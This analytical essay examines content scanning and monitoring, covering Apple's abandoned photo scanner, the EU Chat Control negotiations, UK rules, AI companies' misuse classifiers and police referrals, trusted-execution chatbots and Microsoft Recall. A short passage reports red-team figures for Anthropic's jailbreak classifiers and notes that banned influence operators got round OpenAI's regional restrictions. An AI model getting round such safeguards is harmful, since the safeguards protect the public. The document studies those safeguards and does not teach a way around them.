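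Apple's reversal is important evidence of what a well-resourced company came to believe. It doesn't show that scanning would have expanded, because Apple had no more experience of running the system than its critics did. Apple also had commercial reasons to end a dispute that was damaging its reputation for privacy.

Apple faced lawsuits after it withdrew its scanner. In December 2024 a woman whose abuse as a child had been photographed sued the company in California, on behalf of a possible group of 2,680 victims. She argued that Apple had announced a way to detect such images and then failed to use it, leaving the pictures to circulate. In February 2026 the attorney general of West Virginia also sued Apple over abuse images on iCloud. If claims like these succeed, a company that designs a scanner and then abandons it could be worse off than one that never tried. That would discourage companies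 from publishing designs for others to criticise, which Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for doing.

### The child-protection case

Child-protection bodies argue from the fact that services already scan for known abuse images on a large scale, which critics sometimes overlook. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so voluntarily in the EU, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). When a service adopts end-to-end encryption, its servers can no longer do this. To a victim whose pictures are still circulating, the company has switched off a working safeguard, and client-side scanning would only restore it.

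*歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which collects and lists abuse images in Britain, argued in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and protective of privacy. The claim is reasonable for the matching step, which reveals little about photos that don't match, but it doesn't answer the objection about who controls the list. A coalition of children's rights groups goes further, wanting a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of online child sexual abuse, including grooming.

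Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson made the most detailed technical case for scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Levy was then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson held a similar post at GCHQ, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They argued that the debate should focus on particular harms rather than scanning in general, because sharing known images, grooming and live abuse each call for different tools. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations, but accepted that it needed more work.

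Abelson and colleagues, by contrast, see no possible design that would help the police substantially without serious risk to everyone else. Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust institutions. Levy and Robinson think that careful design and oversight can keep a scanner to its purpose, while Abelson and colleagues think a safe design must still be safe when the people running it are dishonest or under pressure. Abelson and colleagues also doubt the benefit. Facebook reported over 20 million cases of suspected abuse material in one year, but they found no proper statistics on how many led to investigations or convictions. The agencies asking for more scanning are well placed to publish those figures, which would help to settle the argument about benefits.

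### The British scanning power

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Section 121 lets Ofcom require a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content, including in private messages. The Act doesn't mention client-side scanning, but that seems to be the only way an encrypted service could meet such a requirement. WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave the country than weaken their encryption.

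The government kept the power, but in September 2023 a minister, Stephen Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could use it only where technically feasible, and only with technology that met minimum standards of accuracy. Both sides could claim that as a success. Ofcom's statement in November 2026 that it can't make companies scan personal devices favours the critics more. The section on private messages is still law, however, so the protection depends on how Ofcom interprets its powers rather than on an explicit ban.

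### The EU negotiations up to December 2026

The European Commission proposed its law against child sexual abuse in May 2022. In the proposal, the Commission praised end-to-end encryption and named no technology, but the law would have required services to detect known abuse images and, in its more ambitious form, new ones. Abelson and colleagues concluded that no encrypted service could do this without client-side scanning.

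The law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In 2023 Parliament took the position that scanning orders must be approved by a judicial authority, limited in time and used only when there is no milder alternative. The Council did not agree on its mandate until 26 November 2025. In *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, Tsai (2025) quotes an article by the campaigner Ken Macon, who wrote that this version dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. Macon argued that it would still press companies into "voluntary" scanning by rewarding those that scanned and penalising those that didn't.

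Meanwhile, a temporary EU law keeps voluntary scanning legal. Regulation 2026/1881, adopted in July 2026, applies until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. The Council and the Commission now want to make voluntary scanning permanent. This is a publicly visible expansion of how long scanning lasts, though not of what it looks for.

By mid-2026 the main dispute was no longer about encryption. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described a choice between letting services scan all users voluntarily and making them scan suspects. Parliament wants searches limited to particular suspects and known material, with a judge's approval. This would apply to services that can read their users' messages, so it wouldn't need a scanner on every phone. It also fits the demand of Abelson and colleagues that a search should begin only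 after due process.

EU governments disagree about what voluntary scanning should cover. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, which lists at least nine member states that want it to cover known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images. Spain's delegate pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that a Spanish organisation had found on TikTok. The Commission's delegate said that legal uncertainty keeps some providers from searching on a large scale across the EU.

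A round of talks on 29 September ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Ireland, which holds the Council's rotating presidency, had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). By late November the Council was reportedly considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

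The three institutions had provisionally agreed by June to exclude encrypted messages, and France's delegate described the exclusion as a concession that governments had already made to Parliament. On 1 December, the French news service Contexte published a leaked document with the latest negotiating positions. The German Bar Association says that Ireland now proposes to delete the explicit protection for encrypted communications from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reports that, in the association's view, this could allow client-side scanning. Deleting the protection wouldn't oblige any company to scan, but it might give a legal basis to a provider that chose to scan on its users' devices or gave in to pressure to do so.

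The same day, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, publicised an open letter from nearly 600 security and privacy scientists. According to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, they urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate, ahead of talks with Parliament on 8 December. Reuter wrote after the meeting that a deal on 8 December was far from certain. One option under discussion would combine permanent voluntary scanning with wider detection orders, so Parliament's targeted searches would be added to general scanning instead of replacing it.

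Ireland has reason to finish the talks before Lithuania takes over the presidency in January. According to an unnamed Brussels source in Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control*, Lithuania has said it won't put any effort into the proposal. If the talks fail, the temporary regulation will stay in force until April 2028 and will continue to exclude encrypted messages.

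## How AI companies monitor use on their own servers

The EU negotiators' compromise depends on whether a service can read what its users send. AI companies can, and they already check conversations on a large scale without any detection order. Their task is harder than Apple's was, because Apple's scanner checked whether a photo matched a list, while AI companies often have to judge what a person intends to do.

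### From a flag to a decision

Someone might ask ChatGPT over several evenings about a former employer's opening hours, then the building, then guns. Each question could be innocent on its own. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that some risks appear only as a pattern within a long conversation or across several. OpenAI's automated systems therefore examine users' behaviour as well as their words. They include classifiers and blocklists, as well as reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before giving a verdict.

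When these systems flag an account or conversation, a trained employee reads the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behaviour. The employee can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

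Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental-health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It may instead alert a teenager's parents if the teenager has linked accounts with them and shows signs of acute distress.

Companies also use milder responses. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described classifiers that can change how Claude answers during a conversation, as well as warnings or account closures for repeated abuse. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention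 Push*, 2026).

OpenAI reports child abuse material separately from possible violence, and far more often. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. Companies can choose whether to report possible violence to the police, and OpenAI made just over 200 of these reports in the third quarter, a little more than two a day.

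### How long the companies keep chats

How long a company keeps records determines how far back a reviewer can look and how much a court or a thief can obtain. Under its standard terms in 2025, OpenAI kept a chat in the user's history until the user deleted it, then normally erased it within 30 days. It kept requests from other companies' software for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025. If users let it train on their chats, it would keep those chats for up to five years. Otherwise, it would keep them for 30 days after deletion. If its systems flagged a conversation as breaking the rules, it could keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A wrongly flagged conversation could therefore leave a record long after an ordinary chat would have been erased.

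Some business customers can avoid most of this monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer zero data retention to approved customers, which means the companies don't store the text once the model has answered. Automated checks can still run while the model is working, and Anthropic's terms let it keep the classifier's results, but human reviewers have no stored conversation to read. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing is meant to restore some of that visibility. The exemption makes commercial sense because a bank or hospital can't leave its clients' data with a supplier. But it gives the most privacy to the customers with the most bargaining power, and individuals get the standard terms even when they tell ChatGPT about something as personal as a divorce.

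### Clio and the study of use in aggregate

Anthropic has also built Clio, a tool for learning what people do with Claude without having staff read their chats. It described Clio in a December 2024 paper. Claude summarises each conversation in a sample, under instructions to leave out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio discards clusters that come from too few users, and a final automated check looks for any remaining personal information. Staff see topics such as "help with web development" and how common each one is.

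Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the company already knew, and Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. Invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so Clio may be less accurate on real conversations.

Clio has also helped with enforcement. It revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's other classifiers, which had flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

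Clio is more private than reading chats one at a time, but a model still processes every conversation in the sample, and the spam case shows that investigators can trace a cluster back to the accounts in it. Clio's main privacy protection, a rule that hides small groups, also limits its use against violence because it will hide a lone attacker, who doesn't form a cluster.

### Published error rates

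Anthropic has published some of the clearest figures on how often misuse classifiers are wrong. Its Constitutional Classifiers, described in January 2025, use one model to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as Claude writes it, so the system can stop an answer partway through. They mainly screen for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to give a precise rate.

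A new version, described in January 2026, screens every exchange with a check that needs little computing power and sends only suspicious ones to a check that needs more. It refused 0.05% of real traffic. Since hardly anybody asks Claude for help with such weapons, nearly all of those refusals must be mistakes, so 0.05% is close to the false positive rate.

These rates are low, but the case is fairly favourable. Instructions for making a nerve agent are recognisable whoever asks for them, whereas the same violent paragraph may come from a novelist or from someone planning an attack. The classifiers also only block answers, so an innocent user can rephrase, while a mistaken report to the police does much more damage. OpenAI gave no error rate for any stage of its violence monitoring in its April account.

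### A million false alarms

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false flags when dangerous conversations are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose users hold a billion conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 900 true flags and about a million false ones.

If s is the share of dangerous conversations that the detector catches, f is its false positive rate and π is the share of all conversations that are dangerous, the share of flags that are right is

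P = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Here P is about 0.09%, so about one flag in 1,100 is right. For half the flags to be right, f would have to fall to about 0.00009%, or less than one innocent conversation in a million. Anthropic's rate of 0.05% is more than 500 times that.

Companies deal with this by checking in stages. Suppose a second automated check, and then a human reader, each keep 90% of the dangerous conversations that reach them and 1% of the innocent ones.

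| Stage | Dangerous conversations remaining | Innocent conversations remaining | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the first detector | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| After the second check | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% |
| After human review | 729 | about 100 | 88% |

The second check makes human review practical. At five minutes each, reading a million flagged conversations would take one person about 42 years of full-time work, while reading the 10,810 that remain after the second check would take about 900 hours. But staff would still read some 10,000 innocent people's conversations along with 810 dangerous ones, and the whole process would miss 271 of the original 1,000 dangerous conversations.

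The table is also too optimistic because, like Apple's threshold, it is based on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If the second check shared many of the first detector's mistakes and wrongly kept 20% of the innocent conversations instead of 1%, about 200,000 of them would reach human readers and only 0.4% of the flags would be right.

Human reviewers of violent chats also have a harder task than a reviewer at Apple, who could see whether a picture was a ski. They have to predict what a chat's author will do, and often nobody will ever learn whether they were right.

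### The Russian and Iranian influence accounts

Monitoring has worked better against organised groups, which leave more evidence than one person in one conversation. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had disrupted two covert influence campaigns. The Iranian campaign used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian campaign secretly ran a research centre in Latin America and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently did not know who was behind it.

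A filter that only looked for propaganda in ChatGPT's answers might have missed much of the Russian campaign, because the employees wrote a lot of the centre's published research themselves. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported for NPR that the operators gave themselves away by using ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Investigators who can read such updates learn how a campaign is organised and what its operators claim to have achieved, which its public output would not reveal.

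Investigators can also follow one lead to others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier case, from August, that began with AI-generated social media posts. The posts led investigators to a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

However, closing accounts takes away only one of a group's tools. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, but the operators had already got round that restriction, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the groups it banned increasingly used several companies' models. Each company then sees only part of an operation, and a banned group can move its work to another company's model.

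These cases involve political speech, the area into which critics of phone scanning most feared it would expand. OpenAI defines an influence operation by deception, meaning that the people behind it hide who they are or what they want. That is a better test than whether OpenAI dislikes the message, but an exiled dissident writing under a false name also hides who he is. Outsiders can check the public part of OpenAI's findings, such as the fake journalists and the research centre, but they have to trust OpenAI about the chats.

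### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and half-brother, five students and an educator, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), about 25 others were injured and the attacker died by suicide.

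OpenAI confirmed that it had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that staff had considered going to the police (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's rules required for a referral, so they only banned the account. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

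The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and that some wanted to alert the police, but company leaders decided against it. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an account of that report by the law firm Edelson, says OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". The public facts don't support that. They show that OpenAI knew a user had written alarming things about violence eight months before the shooting, but not that it knew about an attack.

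The detector worked in June 2025, so better detection would not have changed the decision. The failures were in the judgement that followed and then in the ban. O'Leary disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the attacker's name. A ban without a referral may even have made matters worse, because it warned the user and meant OpenAI could no longer monitor the account.

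Whether the reviewers were unreasonable depends on how many other accounts looked equally alarming that month, a figure OpenAI hasn't published. If there were five, reporting them all would have taken little effort, and failing to do so is hard to defend. But if there were 50,000, the police would have had almost no way to pick out this one. The people who wanted to call the police were right about this user, but a referral policy has to be judged on everyone it would cover.

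### What changed after the shooting

OpenAI had already begun to loosen its rules for going to the police before the attack became public. O'Leary wrote that it had consulted mental-health and police experts "several months ago". Under the new criteria, OpenAI can go to the police even if a user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. She said OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 under these criteria. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds for automated flags.

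Lower thresholds produce more false flags as well as more true ones. In the illustrative example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% would add 50 true flags. If the false positive rate doubled as a result, it would also add a million false flags.

The 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026 are the first result of the new policy that outsiders can see, but they can't learn much from it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those numbers. The total does suggest that human review removes nearly all the flags, because 200 reports in three months is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

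OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, according to a report that Rijo traces to the BBC. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life. But if the lawyer is right about the replies, OpenAI left out anything ChatGPT may have said to suggest or encourage violence, which can matter a great deal.

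British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026 for not warning the police. No court has ever applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

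Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt at once when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that companies would have to publish their safety plans and statistics, but the bill contains no general duty to report dangerous users to the police. Penalties could reach 3% of global revenue, or 5% for the most serious offences. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year.

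*Bill C-34 at a glance*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, finds no duty in the bill to search proactively for harmful content. But the bill would in effect require automated checks on what people tell chatbots, because a company can't interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless something checks every message for such intentions. The bill excludes private messaging features, so it wouldn't require these checks on messages between two people. Department of Justice Canada's own review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights that the bill affects.

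### Server monitoring and the scanning record

Unlike client-side scanning, server monitoring doesn't use a person's own phone to monitor them. It also needs no detector on the user's device for attackers to study, and a user who dislikes the terms can stop using the service.

Expanding the scope of monitoring, though, is easier than it would have been on the iPhone. A new list would have left a trace on the phone, but an AI company can edit a policy or retrain a classifier on its own servers without changing anything on the user's device.

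OpenAI has already changed its rules on violence. In August 2025, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism, it said that it "may" refer users to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By April 2026 it said that it does notify the police, and it had dropped "serious physical" from its description of the harm. The dropped words may only reflect loose drafting. The relaxed criteria that O'Leary described are a real expansion, though OpenAI announced them openly and they serve the original purpose of preventing violence. They show how quickly monitoring can expand after a tragedy, but they are not evidence that monitoring for killers turns into monitoring for dissidents. OpenAI faces lawsuits and meetings with ministers when it misses a killer, but a person it wrongly flags may never find out.

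TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that OpenAI said in 2025 it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. Only the company's own policy prevents such referrals, and this limit could be the next to change.

Governments and litigants who had no part in the monitoring also seek stored chats. OpenAI reported 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other information, such as account details. Its policy is to comply only with valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury. Those numbers are small, but a single civil case can involve far more chats. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have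 erased, including ones that users had deleted. That obligation ended in September, but in January 2026 a judge upheld an order to give the news organisations 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who were not suspected of anything.

Thieves want the logs too. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had exposed a database with more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats. Chat services would store many old conversations even if nobody monitored them, because users like to return to them. Monitoring adds to the danger mainly when it makes a company keep text for longer, as Anthropic's two-year rule for flagged conversations does.

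Monitoring could also make people confide less. Al-Sibai described users' anger at OpenAI's 2025 announcement, but angry people often keep using a service as before. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, provided better evidence in 2016. He found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism, which were legal to read, fell after Edward Snowden revealed the US government's mass surveillance in June 2013. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because people may fear a government more than a company, and a chatbot offers personal help that an encyclopaedia doesn't.

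AI companies could test this themselves. OpenAI could use a tool like Clio to compare how often people raised suicide, violence or crime before and after its August 2025 announcement, and again after the news from Tumbler Ridge. The comparison would have to allow for changes in ChatGPT and in who uses it. A drop would matter for safety as well as privacy, because someone who stops telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts won't see its crisis hotline numbers, and may turn to a model on a laptop that no company monitors.

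## Monitoring AI use on the user's own device

When someone runs an open-weight model on a laptop, the classifiers and reviewers that OpenAI and Anthropic use on their servers can't check the conversation. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study that Google commissioned, lists better privacy among the possible benefits of running AI on personal devices, but that privacy also protects someone planning an attack.

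Some online services now offer similar privacy by running the model on a server in a way meant to stop even their own staff from reading the chats. If many people move to local models and services like these, anyone who wants to check AI use will have to run the check on the user's device or inside the sealed part of the server, or do without one.

### A chatbot whose operator cannot read the chats

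Confer is an AI assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal. It is designed to keep conversations unreadable to the operator, hackers and the police, as Goodin reported in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (2026). This is harder than protecting messages between friends, because the model has to read a question to answer it. According to Heise's *Confer*, the model needs a server with graphics processors, and whoever runs that server would normally have access to it.

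Confer therefore runs its models in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The user's device encrypts messages using a passkey, a login secret that people usually unlock with a fingerprint or face scan. Open-weight models inside the protected area then process the messages, according to Storyboard18's *Moxie Marlinspike launches privacy first alternative to ChatGPT*. Confer publishes its source code, and users can verify that the server is running it.

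*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a similar design from Stanford University, in which a user's device establishes trust in a remote server in three steps.

1. The device and the protected area agree on a secret key. In the usual way of doing this, the device picks a secret number a and sends aG, where G is a public point on an elliptic curve, and the protected area picks b and sends bG. Each multiplies what it receives by its own number, so both get abG. An eavesdropper who sees aG and bG can't practically work out abG.
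2. The protected area proves what it is. Without this step, the operator could pick b on an ordinary server and read everything. The hardware therefore provides an attestation, a signed report that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 chip running in its confidential mode.
3. The two sides exchange encrypted, signed messages. Each includes a number that they use only once, so an attacker can't record a message and send it again.

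Running a model in a trusted execution environment can slow it down. In *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments*, a simple version took 1.87 times as long as normal because the main processor and the AI chip had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Trusted execution environments also have security weaknesses, and Portnoy and Klosowski argue that using them doesn't end the conflict between AI and secure messaging.

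An operator could still put a misuse classifier inside the protected area, next to the model. If the classifier only stopped the model from answering, nothing about the conversation would have to leave that area. An alert to the operator's staff would break that secrecy, as any scanner's report does. Attestation that covered the classifier would give users a safeguard beyond Apple's promises, because they could tell when the operator had replaced it. They still might not know what the new classifier was looking for.

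Marlinspike opposes AI companies' surveillance of their users, according to Constantin's *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (2026). The phrase "mass surveillance" fits a system that stores chats and refers people to the police much better than it fits a filter that refuses a request and keeps no record. An operator that can't read chats gives up the kind of investigation that exposed the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The loss would matter more if the largest services made the same choice. Meta has taken a step in that direction with a WhatsApp feature that promises private conversations with its AI, described in TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

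### Warnings, blocks and reports

Phones already check some of their owners' content. The proposed checks use similar technology but respond differently to what they find.

| Check | What it looks for | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Sensitive Content Warnings | Nudity in Google Messages | Warns the user | In use |
| Apple's Communication Safety | Nudity in Messages, FaceTime and some other Apple features | Warns the user, and blocks in some cases | In use |
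| British plan for children's devices | Nudity in the camera and every app | Blocks the image | Government preparing a law |
| Apple's 2021 photo scanner | Copies of known abuse images | Reports to Apple after about 30 matches | Abandoned |

Apple announced Communication Safety on the same day in August 2021 as its photo scanner. A classifier on a child's phone looks for nudity in pictures that the child receives or is about to send. If it finds any, the phone blurs the picture, warns the child and suggests ways to get help. In the original plan, the phone would also have alerted the parents of a child under 13 who viewed or sent the picture anyway. Critics warned that this could endanger children with abusive parents or reveal a gay child's sexuality to a hostile family. Apple removed the alert before releasing the feature that December. It has since extended the check to more of its apps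 and made it the default for younger children. Apple doesn't learn when a phone detects nudity.

Google announced its version in October 2024. It blurs pictures that may contain nudity and asks users to think before they send one. It is on by default for under-18s, and adults can turn it on. A component called SafetyCore analyzes the pictures on the phone. Google installed it on many Android phones without clearly telling their owners, and some were angry when they discovered it in early 2025. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, defended SafetyCore because it sent no results to Google, but wished Google had made it open source.

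### Britain's plan to block nude images

The British government wants to go beyond warnings. On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude pictures on phones and tablets. The UK Government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* notes that Apple's check didn't cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps. Ministers wanted a device-wide block that only people who proved they were adults could turn off. They told the companies to do this "without threatening privacy or collecting any data".

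The plan has one strong argument in its favour, which is that a filter in the camera might stop a child from taking a new sexual image, while a list of known images can't. In 2024, 91% of online child sexual abuse reports included material that children had produced themselves, often because someone had groomed or blackmailed them. The UK Government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) adds that a British service for children who want their pictures taken off the internet received 19 reports of sexual blackmail in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Some of that increase may be because more children know about the service.

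The deadline passed without a deal. On 8 September, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments", including progress on blocking nude pictures instead of blurring them (Nandy, 2026, *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). She said this was still not enough and promised a law, though the government would reconsider if the companies acted first. She gave no date, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*.

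Ministers need a new law because Ofcom's existing powers don't cover devices. Ofcom can order the scanning of private messages only with accredited technology, and Martin reports that the accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September. By mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools.

On 1 December, Lynch (2026) reported in *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* that, according to Nandy, ministers were considering a wider measure, which would require every smartphone to carry software that blocks child sexual abuse images. About 50 Labour MPs were reportedly among those asking for this. Adults could turn off the nudity filter by proving their age, but abuse images are illegal for everyone, so the new filter would presumably stay on for all users. The government has moved from the nudity filter to considering this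 one in six months, and no law yet requires either.

### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft's Recall feature caused an outcry even though it neither searched for forbidden material nor reported anything. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 for a new range of Windows laptops. Recall would take a picture of the screen every few seconds, and AI on the laptop would make the pictures searchable, so someone could find a half-remembered recipe by describing it. Microsoft said the pictures would stay on the laptop.

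Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, examined an early version of Recall and found that malware on the laptop could read the text it had collected. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a working demonstration of this. Recall made a break-in much more damaging, because a thief could get a record of what the owner had read and written over weeks or months. Microsoft had also planned to turn it on by default. Britain's data protection regulator asked the company about its safeguards.

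On 7 June Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on. Six days later it withdrew Recall from the laptops' 18 June launch. In September it described a redesign that encrypted the pictures, processed them in a trusted execution environment and let users remove Recall. The redesign also included a filter meant to leave out passwords and card numbers. Volunteer testers received the new version in November 2024. In December Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware found that Recall still saved some credit card and Social Security numbers despite the filter. The general release began in April 2025.

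The redesign gave control to the laptop's owner but not to people who sent the owner messages. If a sender set a message to disappear after a day, the recipient's laptop could still keep a picture of it. In May 2025 Signal's Windows app began blocking Recall's screenshots by default. The Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard added their own blocks in July. By November 2026 Signal was also blocking Apple's and Google's AI assistants from reading its chats on the screen, according to *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* (Cluley, 2026).

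### Objections to scanning and to reporting

The best comparison between scanning and reporting comes from two features Apple announced in August 2021, both designed to examine pictures on the phone. Apple abandoned the one that would have reported to the company. The other, Communication Safety, lost its alert to parents and spread to more apps with little protest. The comparison is imperfect because Communication Safety was for children's accounts and a parent could turn it off. Still, it suggests that many people will accept a scan if its result stays on the phone.

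A filter's mistake does much less harm when the phone doesn't report it to anyone. Suppose a teenager's phone handles 50 innocent pictures a day and a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If the filter only blocks pictures, the teenager loses an ordinary one about once every 20 days, which is annoying but visible. If ten million such phones reported each detection to the police, they would send 500,000 false reports a day. The British plan would still have to keep errors low, since a phone that blocks a picture of a rash could stop a child from showing it to a doctor. But a legal duty to make nude pictures "impossible" would push companies towards filters that block anything doubtful.

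But reporting can't be the only objection, because Signal opposes the British plan even though the plan forbids companies to collect any data. In *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026), Signal objects to scanning everyone's content "on the presumption of nudity" and to the age checks. The age checks create a new disclosure, because an adult who wants an unfiltered phone must prove their age to someone. Signal also argues that surveillance and censorship capabilities "never remain narrowly scoped", as quoted in Neowin's *Signal accuses UK government of using child safety as cover*.

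Speed cameras and banknote detectors show that "never" is too strong, but the underlying worry is reasonable, because a filter that already examines every picture needs only a small update to start reporting what it finds. Researchers would be more likely to notice this than a new entry in an unreadable list, since the phone would have to send something out. By then, however, the filter would already be on every phone, and removing it might be illegal.

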